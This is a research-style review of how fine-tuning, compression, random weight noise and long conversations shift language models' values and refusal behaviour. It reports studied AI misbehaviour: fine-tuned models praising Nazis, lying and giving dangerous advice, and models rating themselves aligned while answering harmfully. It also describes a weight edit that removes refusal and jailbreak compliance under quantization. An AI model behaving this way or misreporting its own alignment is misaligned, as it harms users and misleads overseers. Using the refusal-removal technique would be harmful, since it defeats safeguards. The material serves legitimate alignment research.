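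To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing reply. When they marked the supporting replies as better, support on immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and by 0.15 with SimPO. It did not change with PPO, which penalizes the model for moving away from its supervised fine-tuned version, but weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. Values therefore tend to settle early because of the data developers commonly use, but later training can still move them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in Gemini, where most safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but it did not extend the claim to other models.

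### Why training on one task affects another

Training lowers a loss, L, which is high when the model gives the training reply a low probability. One step on a training example u moves the weights by −η∇L(u), where the gradient ∇L(u) lists how the loss responds to each weight and η is the step size. Now take a dilemma v that appears nowhere in the training data, and let m(v) be the model's margin on it. The step changes that margin by approximately

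Δm(v) ≈ −η ∇m(v) · ∇L(u).

The change in the margin is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, which is unlikely to be exactly true in a network that uses the same weights for every topic. Suppose a model has two weights, ∇L(u) is (3, 1), ∇m(v) is (2, 0) and η is 0.01. Each step then lowers the margin by 0.06. If the gradients stayed the same, fifty steps would lower the margin from 2 to −1, and the probability of the original choice would fall from 88% to 27%.

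*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, gives a version of this formula for language models. It multiplies three terms: how the training example pushes the model's output, how far the gradients for the training prompt and a second prompt overlap, and how the result translates into probabilities for the second prompt. The overlap term, known as the neural tangent kernel, largely determines where the effects of training spread. It stays relatively stable during training in the examples analysed in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites similar evidence from fine-tuning language models. If the term is stable, the side effects of a narrow dataset are partly predictable before training begins.

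### The insecure-code experiment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not mention them. Afterwards, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

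The experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Training on insecure code therefore caused broad misalignment only when users had not asked for the code to be insecure.

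*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that models fine-tuned on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as those fine-tuned on the original version, but did not show the broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the flawed code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

The teaching control did not prevent misalignment as fully as it first appeared to. When Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions inside a message about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 models from that control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. With the same wording, the rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o models from the teaching control and near zero for models trained on secure code. At least in GPT-4.1, the legitimate requests had confined the misalignment to contexts like those in training without preventing it.

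The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test and 13.4 points on a general alignment test. It also cites work that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more, with a correlation of −0.60. Some of this correlation is probably due to errors in the initial score, which is also used to calculate the change.

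### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than code could also cause misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. They measured misalignment as the share of replies to 44 unrelated prompts that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

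A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so fine-tuning can cause misalignment without wearing away safety training. Reinforcement learning also caused it in o3-mini, which received only a score for each answer and had no harmful text to imitate. The researchers take this as a sign that training drew on something the model had already learned.

To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the 2.1 million directions by how much their activity had increased. They then tested the top thousand by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it writes. Ten directions had strong effects. Adding the most important one,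 which they called the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed its activations along that direction.

After fine-tuning on insecure code, further training on just 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment on the team's tests, and the examples didn't have to be about ethics. Dubiński and colleagues later trained on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat and found that some misalignment remained. With the same Python-string prompt as in their mixed-data experiment, the retrained GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 0% for a model never trained on the insecure code.

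*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened directions related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened ones related to refusal and the assistant's identity. Steering one direction in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Steering random directions had almost no effect. However, some of the directions that best induced misalignment did not remove it from fine-tuned models, so a direction that can produce a behaviour is not always responsible for it.

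Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This average uses the best layer in each case, so it somewhat overstates the relationship. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same. When a model was prompted to play an evil character, the harmfulness of its answers showed no such relationship with distance.

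These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil persona everywhere. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which training strengthens several bad characters, each mostly in contexts like the training data. An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues fits the weaker version well. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

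### Self-reports after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning gave a model a consistent bad character, asking the model about itself could reveal the change. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets. They compared its behaviour on 350 questions with several kinds of self-report. In one, the model read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose which it resembled more.

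| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows behaved harmfully but always described themselves as aligned. They also disowned their harmful answers. When shown one of its real replies beside a substitute, the insecure-code model picked the real one as its own 97% of the time for harmless replies, but only 14% of the time for its most harmful ones.

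A forced choice between self-descriptions can therefore show no change after a large change in behaviour. A graded self-assessment did detect a shift. On a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, the three models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning. But they had the same kind of harmful behaviour as models that reported it openly, so the size of a shift in self-report is a poor guide to the size of the shift in behaviour. Tests of behaviour can also miss harmful answers, because these models did not give them every time. A researcher who samples one answer per question will find fewer than one who samples ten.

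### Elasticity

Fine-tuning seems to change values easily, but *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the change is shallow, because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. This tendency, called elasticity, implies both resistance, meaning that a pretrained model is hard to change, and rebound, meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster when trained in the opposite direction.

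Their formal argument treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. Write k for the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l for the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The theorem states that as l grows, both get worse and

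dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little extra training damages the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof assumes that probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning happens after the earlier training, with its own learning rate and stopping point, so the factor k is not a forecast for any particular model.

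To test resistance, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and collected text from each. They then trained later versions on text from earlier ones, and earlier versions on text from later ones. Training later versions on earlier text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions use different texts, so part of the gap may arise because the earlier version's text is easier to predict.

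Ji and colleagues tested rebound more directly. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and repeated the experiment with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher safety or sentiment scores, but those scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The experiments measured the safety and sentiment of replies, which are narrower than values.

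Later work supports parts of this picture and challenges others. *Representational Inertia* (2026) feeds activations from a pretrained model into the later layers of its fine-tuned version and finds that much of the pretrained behaviour returns, including lower refusal rates, so the old behaviour is evidently still recoverable. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some training examples cause much more reversion than others, which a theory based only on dataset size cannot explain. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) models the outcome as the result of two opposing forces, a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current state. The strength of the rebound depends on how narrow the earlier training was.

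*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that any small disturbance returns a model to its pretrained state. Models were pretrained on data that included text about well-behaved AI, post-trained, and then fine-tuned further on harmless data. They did not revert to the level of alignment they had at the end of pretraining. This does not contradict the rebound experiments, which used data that directly opposed the earlier training. The controls in the emergent misalignment experiments also count against the idea, because fine-tuning on small datasets of secure code or correct advice did not make models broadly misaligned. The content of the new data seems to matter at least as much as its small size.

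### How the training objective changes the damage

The outcome also depends on what the training procedure rewards. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models for the same tasks, such as school mathematics, using six objectives and otherwise identical settings. Four of them are especially informative:

- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the sample reply.
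- Inoculation prompting does the same but adds instructions to some training prompts that ask for bad behaviour, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it.
- ORPO adds a term that raises the probability of a safe reply relative to an unsafe one.
- A KL penalty charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the original.

The paper measured values with questions about the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, scored by how likely the model was to give the answer that fits the trait. It uses "persona drift" to mean a rise in this score after training, measured in short exchanges, not a change during a conversation.

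Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to a few hundred thousand tokens of mathematics mostly produced changes too small to distinguish from noise. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary fine-tuning clearly raised the Dark Triad scores, even though every training answer was correct and harmless. Inoculation prompting raised them by about as much. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change at any amount of training. The KL penalty's result is unsurprising because it directly limits changes in the model's output, much as the penalty in PPO kept opinions stable in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

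ORPO's advantage is harder to interpret, because its safe and unsafe pairs give the model extra information about safety. DPO also used such pairs and its scores still rose, so the pairs alone cannot explain ORPO's advantage. ORPO may also have protected the model partly because the model learned less. After 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. The readout consists of questions with set answers, so the same doubts apply to it as to the self-reports of misaligned models.

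The methods ranked differently on resistance to jailbreaks. After the most training, attacks on the inoculated model succeeded only 9.3% of the time, close to ORPO's 8.7%. Inoculation prompting therefore seemed to protect refusals but not the traits behind the Dark Triad scores. The evidence is mixed, though, because averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 10.1% after inoculation prompting and 11.5% with the KL penalty.

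### Recovery without reversal of the weight edit

A penalty on changes in output limits what the model does. One might hope to get the same assurance by checking how far the weights have moved, but Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show why that can fail. They took five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and edited the weights to remove refusal. If s is the direction in the activations that carries refusal, the full edit replaces each relevant weight matrix W with

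W′ = W − s sᵀW,

so that the matrix can no longer write anything along s. For two of the models they used a partial version of the edit. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the replies are refusals. The refusal rate rose back to 61% on average, and in one model, SOLAR-10.7B, it recovered completely. On average the edit lost 69% of its effect. If training had done this by reversing the edit, the component along s should have grown back by a similar proportion, but it grew back by only about 1%.

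Most of the edited model's refusals came back after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning cancelled very little of the edit to its weights. Let E be the edit, U the later change from fine-tuning, and f the fraction of E that U cancels. The edited model lies at distance |E| from the original, and the fine-tuned model lies at distance |E + U|, which is at least (1 − f)|E|. Glass and colleagues found that f was at most 0.79% in any run, so the fine-tuned model was at most 0.8% closer to the original weights than the edited model had been, and possibly further away.

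The training must have restored refusal by some other route through the network, which the study does not identify. Across all 20 runs, including some with reinforcement learning and some with an edit that shortened replies, recovery of behaviour correlated weakly with recovery of the edited direction (0.23, not significant). Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But the main finding does not depend on that correlation, because behaviour recovered almost fully in some runs where the edited direction stayed over 98% suppressed.

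Glass and colleagues measured refusal and brevity, so whether broader values can return in the same way is still untested. Their result still shows that distance in weights is not a general measure of distance in behaviour, and there is no obvious reason for values to be an exception. The size of a weight change is useful for describing how large the intervention was, but researchers have to measure the model's values again to learn how it affected them.

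## How quantization, pruning and random noise change a model's values

Any change that rounding, pruning or random noise causes in a model's values is a side effect, because nobody chooses these weight changes for that purpose.

### Three ways to disturb the weights

Quantization usually works on small groups of weights, often 64 or 128 at a time. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, in which software finds the smallest and largest weights in a group, spaces the permitted values evenly between them, and moves each weight to the nearest one. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen permitted values leave fifteen gaps of 0.05, so a weight of 0.127 becomes 0.15, and no weight moves by more than 0.025. If one unusual weight doubled the width of the range to 1.5, the gaps would double to 0.10, and the other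 weights could move by up to 0.05.

This method is called round-to-nearest. Two popular alternatives use calibration text, a sample of writing that shows which activations are typical. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding them.

Pruning needs a rule for which weights to set to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest. Wanda, a method that also uses calibration text, scores the weight in row i and column j as

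importance = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how large the input to that weight tends to be, as Rath and Maliakkal (2026) explain in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*. A weight of 0.02 with a typical input of 50 scores 1.0, and a weight of 0.3 with a typical input of 2 scores 0.6, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first. SparseGPT also changes the surviving weights, to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to the original, according to Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *ACE-Compression*.

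Adding Gaussian noise is simpler. The researcher draws a random number from a bell curve for each weight and adds it to that weight. No product needs this, but it shows how changes with no pattern affect a model.

The methods that use calibration text are designed to preserve what each layer computes on ordinary writing. This may do little to protect behaviour that ordinary writing rarely triggers, such as refusing a disguised request.

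### The margin model

A small change e in the weights moves the margin on a dilemma by about ∇m · e, by the same reasoning as for a training step. If e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every weight, this movement follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ = s|∇m|. The noise is as likely to strengthen the model's choice as to weaken it. The choice flips only if the noise pushes against it by more than the margin, which happens with probability

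P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ equal to 1, a choice with a margin of 2 flips about 2% of the time, a margin of 1 flips 16% of the time, and a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time.

The number of flips across a whole test depends on how many choices are close, which *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes as the density of margins near zero. For small disturbances, the share of choices that flip is about 0.8 × σ × that density. If 10% of dilemmas have margins between −0.5 and 0.5, the density there is 0.1 per unit, and a disturbance with σ = 0.5 flips about 4% of all choices.

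The same rounding method applied to the same weights always gives the same error, so treating that error as random noise is an approximation. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this approximation in *The Vulnerability Window* by quantizing reward models, which score replies so that developers can train on the better ones or show them to users. They recorded which of two replies the model scored higher, which measures judgements of quality rather than a chat model's own priorities. Four ways of rounding to 4 bits reversed between 1.1% and 12.3% of these decisions. In every setting, at least 89% of the reversals occurred where the original gap between the two scores was less than 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of reversals in all 30 combinations of model and method, typically by 20–45%.

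The formula was less accurate for chat models judging which of two replies was better. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins of 3σ to 5σ. A chat model choosing between two actions in a dilemma is more like these judges than like a reward model, so the formula could underestimate flips in value choices too.

A disturbance can also do more than add noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues on 16 language models, in which quantization mostly shrank margins. In its own tests on a small decision-making model, rounding instead shifted all the margins downwards by a similar amount, reaching −1.23 at 3 bits. One equation covers all these cases:

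new margin = c × old margin + b + noise.

If c is 0.8 and the other terms are zero, no choice flips, but every choice becomes easier to flip later. A shift b is more serious for values because it favours one side. Suppose positive margins mean that the model prefers honesty to loyalty, c and σ are 1, and b is −0.5. Honest choices with a margin of 1 then flip 31% of the time and loyal choices with a margin of −1 flip only 7% of the time, so the model as a whole moves towards loyalty. If b were zero, both would flip 16% of the time and, with equal numbers of each, the average would not move.

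### A shared order of failure

If margins determine what survives, different kinds of damage should break the same things first. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* tested this on eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers damaged each model in seven ways: Gaussian noise, zeroing random weights, silencing random neurons, removing random layers, Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They scored 16 tasks, including arithmetic, naming capital cities and answering science questions.

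They described each task's decline with the formula

share of ability left ≈ exp(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. When a task with n = 1 keeps 80% of its score above chance, a task with n = 2 keeps 64% and a task with n = 4 keeps 41%. The kind of damage affects only h, so if the formula is right, tasks should fail in the same order whatever the damage.

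Within each model, tasks failed in largely the same order under different kinds of damage. The median correlation between the orders under two kinds of random damage was 0.90, and the correlation between the orders under random damage and under the three compression methods was 0.875. Tasks that the undamaged model answered with larger margins withstood more damage. The margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks, and it predicted fragility better than the model's original accuracy did in six of seven models. In an exploratory analysis, fragility was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so doubling a task's margin would cut its fragility to about a quarter.

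The answer format also mattered. Choosing from a list was the most robust to damage. Writing a bare answer was about 1.5 times as fragile, and writing the answer twice in a fixed template was about eight times as fragile, mostly because the damaged models failed to follow the template.

The pattern held only partly under GPTQ. Each model's tasks failed in an order that matched its response to random damage, but the order differed between models, with a median correlation of only 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT. Tasks with long answers, such as writing code or reasoning in steps, often changed their place in the order. Margins were also much better at predicting which tasks would fail than which individual facts would be lost. Among facts that a model knew before compression, the correlation between margin and survival was only about 0.1.

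These tests all measured capability. Applying the result to values assumes that a preference for honesty over loyalty has a margin that behaves like the margin on an arithmetic question, and that the disturbance doesn't consistently push values in one direction. Random errors lower an arithmetic score whichever wrong answers they produce, but a value has no correct answer, so flips in opposite directions cancel and only a consistent shift shows in the average. If both assumptions hold, they lead to two predictions that are easy to test. A model's most nearly tied priorities should change first under any kind of damage, and its values should look more stable in forced choices than in written replies.

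### Refusal and the safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights within which random perturbations leave its average safety intact. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is a fairly small perturbation, so one might expect the quantized model to stay inside the basin and refuse harmful requests as before.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* tested that expectation on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the user asked. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. In the free start, it wrote its own replies from the beginning to 400 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get around refusal).

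An 8-bit copy of each model served as the null comparison. When the start of the reply was forced, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three 8-bit models' replies matched the original word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. The verdict changes went both ways and nearly cancelled, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. A changed verdict on one request is therefore weak evidence that rounding had a systematic effect.

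The 4-bit copies of two models shifted systematically, in opposite directions. Under a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama-3.2-3B did not change under a forced start, but under a free start its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

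The study used several artificial copies to test whether any error of that size would have had the same effect. If W is the original weights and E the rounding error, the real 4-bit copy is W + E. One artificial copy used the reversed error (W − E), and others used half or double the error. Three more used the same error shuffled among neighbouring weights, and three used Gaussian noise of the same size instead.

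| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled or Gaussian, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in compliance. Compliance changed almost in proportion to the real error. Reversing the error also reversed the estimated direction of the change, though neither reversed copy by itself differed significantly from the original. Shuffled and Gaussian errors of the same size changed compliance by close to zero on average.

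The formula for small weight changes suggests why size alone does not predict the shift. Let g be the gradient of the margin between complying and refusing, averaged over all the prompts. An error E moves the average margin by about

g · E = |g| |E| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two. Suppose there are only two weights and g is (1, 0). The errors (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) all have length 1, but they move the average margin by 0.6, −0.6 and 0. Doubling any of them doubles its effect, and reversing it reverses the effect, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

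Individual random errors can change compliance even when their average effect is near zero. For Llama-3.2-3B, the six artificial errors shifted compliance by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real copy's shift of −10.3 points is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real copy's shift is nearly three standard deviations from the average. Six draws are too few to say how unusual either shift is. The shuffled errors also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by nearly 5 points on average, so some of its shift may come from the sizes of the individual errors rather than their arrangement. The study shows that each shift depends on the particular error, but it doesn't establish whether rounding errors have unusual effects or are just individual draws from a wide range. In the margin model, each 4-bit copy has its own b,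 which could be large in the copy a user downloads even if it averages zero over many copies.

Results from other 4-bit methods fit this reading. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp 4-bit format, shifted neither model significantly, though it changed the verdict on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. A standard quality check would not have identified the copies that shifted. The half-size error barely changed how well Llama-3.2-3B predicted text, yet it lowered compliance by 5.8 points.

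These results are consistent with the safety basin but make it less reassuring. Random errors of this size left the compliance rate intact on average. Within the same region, though, individual answers flipped, and some specific errors changed the overall rate, including those in the models people actually release.

The evidence comes from three small models and concerns refusal, which can change separately from broader values. The size of the shifts is also uncertain. The automated judge missed many replies that began to comply and were then cut off, and human labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33.

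### Flips that averages hide

Social bias is closer to values than refusal is, because it concerns how a model judges different groups of people. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized copies of each of ten models and tested them on 13 bias datasets. Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

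If 10% of answers become biased and another 10% become unbiased, a fifth of the answers have changed but the average has not. Shewale and colleagues found that changes nearly cancelled out in this way in a reward model with a billion parameters. Rounding moved its accuracy only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

The 21% comes from a dataset of conversations in which another model labelled the replies. That model labelled too many replies as biased on some datasets, so the flip rates there are upper limits. On two datasets with fixed answer options, which needed no grader, 13–14% of answers flipped. Any tiny disturbance would probably have caused some of these flips, as happened in the 8-bit refusal test.

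Hua and colleagues found that highly uncertain answers flipped 10–20% of the time, while confident ones flipped less than 2% of the time on most datasets. The margin model predicts this difference. When they trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped. This is some evidence that uncertainty causes flips, though the training may have changed other things too.

In some groups, the flips did not cancel out. Biased answers about men rose by 1.6% across all the models, but by 18.6% in one copy of a small Qwen model. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in a copy of a larger one. Average scores changed significantly in about 2% of comparisons at 8 bits and, depending on the method, in 9% to 13% at 4 bits.

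Larger models were no safer on this measure. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, however, one method flipped 6.8% of decisions in a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.2% in one with 8 billion. The two studies may disagree because they counted different things. Larger margins protect individual decisions from noise, but an average changes significantly only if the individual changes go mostly in one direction, which can also happen in an altered copy of a large model.

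### Why studies disagree on direction

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* (2024) found no consistent trend in social bias as models were quantized to fewer bits. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization could make generated text less toxic but tended to make it slightly more stereotyped and unfair.

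Whether quantization appears to raise or lower a model's bias can depend on the test. When Marcuzzi and colleagues rounded Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with AWQ, the share of sentence pairs in which it assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. But its bias score on questions with too little information to answer rose from 3.8 to 13.0. The 3-bit copy also lost about 20 points of accuracy on a general knowledge test, so lost ability probably explains some of the rise. The 4-bit copy lost no accuracy on that test, yet its bias score on the unanswerable questions still rose to 7.0. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell slightly under the same 4-bit method, from 2.2 to 1.6.

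Pruning also has mixed effects. Rath and Maliakkal gave models texts about two people and asked questions such as which of them did something, when the text did not say and the right answer was "unknown". They measured how often the models chose the stereotyped answer. Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised this rate from 28.2% to 51.9%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%. The same pruning left Gemma-2-9B's rate at 6.5% and lowered Phi-3.5-mini's from 14.9% to 14.4%.

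Rath and Maliakkal conclude that pruning which preserves fluency is the most dangerous kind, because the fluency hides the rise in bias. Only one of their three models supports this at 50% sparsity. At 70%, all three chose stereotyped answers far more often than before, but they did so 33% to 41% of the time, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Gemma's perplexity also rose to more than seven times its original value. At this sparsity, the models seem more likely to be losing the ability to answer than acquiring a prejudice.

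A model so damaged that it picks at random would choose the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs, which counts as perfectly unbiased. On Rath and Maliakkal's questions, it would choose the stereotype a third of the time, which counts as far more biased than the original Gemma. There is little reason to expect compression in general to shift measured bias in one direction, because different copies lean different ways and the same damage can raise the bias score on one test and lower it on another.

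### Moral and value questionnaires

Very few studies have directly tested the values of compressed models. Li, Ning and colleagues included ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, in a set of trustworthiness tests. To keep the loss of accuracy on those tests within 2%, they recommend 4-bit weights for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 8-bit weights for smaller ones. But ETHICS scores a model's answers against human ones, so it measures whether the model can identify what people consider wrong, not how it would rank values such as honesty and loyalty.

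The closest evidence comes from personality tests. Ning and colleagues gave 13 psychological questionnaires to six models and their compressed copies. Removing half the weights changed the profiles more than 4-bit quantization did, and compression tended to raise Dark Triad scores. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on mathematics also raised these scores, so both increases might come from a general loss of precision in the effects of post-training. Alternatively, damaged models might give less extreme answers, which would raise any score that started near the bottom of its scale.

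*When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into sixteen types by four letters. Nine of the twelve 4-bit copies had the same type as their originals. The other three changed in the thinking/feeling letter, which separates deciding by logic from deciding by values and the effect on people. Two copies of Qwen2.5-14B moved towards feeling, and one copy of a Mistral model moved towards thinking. Each letter shows only which side of a threshold the underlying score falls on, so these counts are a poor measure of how far the scores moved.

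Neither study included an 8-bit copy as a null comparison, so their results can't show how much of the movement was noise. Kovač and colleagues' PVQ-40 results for Mixtral and its 4-bit copy do concern values, but they show how consistent each version was across topics, not whether the copy kept the original's priorities.

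## How a long conversation changes the values a model expresses

The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so any change in the values a model expresses must come from the growing context. Most studies of such changes are about persona drift, which is movement away from the model's default or assigned character. Researchers have proposed four causes: early instructions lose influence as later text accumulates, the model imitates its own earlier replies, it comes to agree with the user, or the conversation draws it towards a different character.

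### Fading instructions

Models may drift from their instructions in long conversations because the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation grows, an explanation called attention decay. Attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. These contributions are shares of a fixed total, so each new message can reduce the system prompt's share. If all tokens had equal shares, a 300-token system prompt would have half the total after 300 tokens of conversation and 1% after 30,000. Real models spread attention unevenly, so the system prompt's share may fall more slowly. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, trace this explanation to 2024 work on chatbots by Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds.

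Instructions about values also lose effect over a long conversation. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B, in the first turn only, to express either strong benevolence or its opposite, and then asked 100 questions in random order. Both instructions had less and less effect as the questions went on, so the models were not moving steadily towards or away from benevolence.

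In one study, repeating the instruction reduced drift but did not stop it, so dilution may not be the whole cause. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played students with ADHD. They rated how strongly the character showed 18 symptoms, so they measured an assigned character, not the models' own values. Repeating the full character description cut drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22–27%. Each reminder applied to only one reply, so permanent reminders might reduce drift more.

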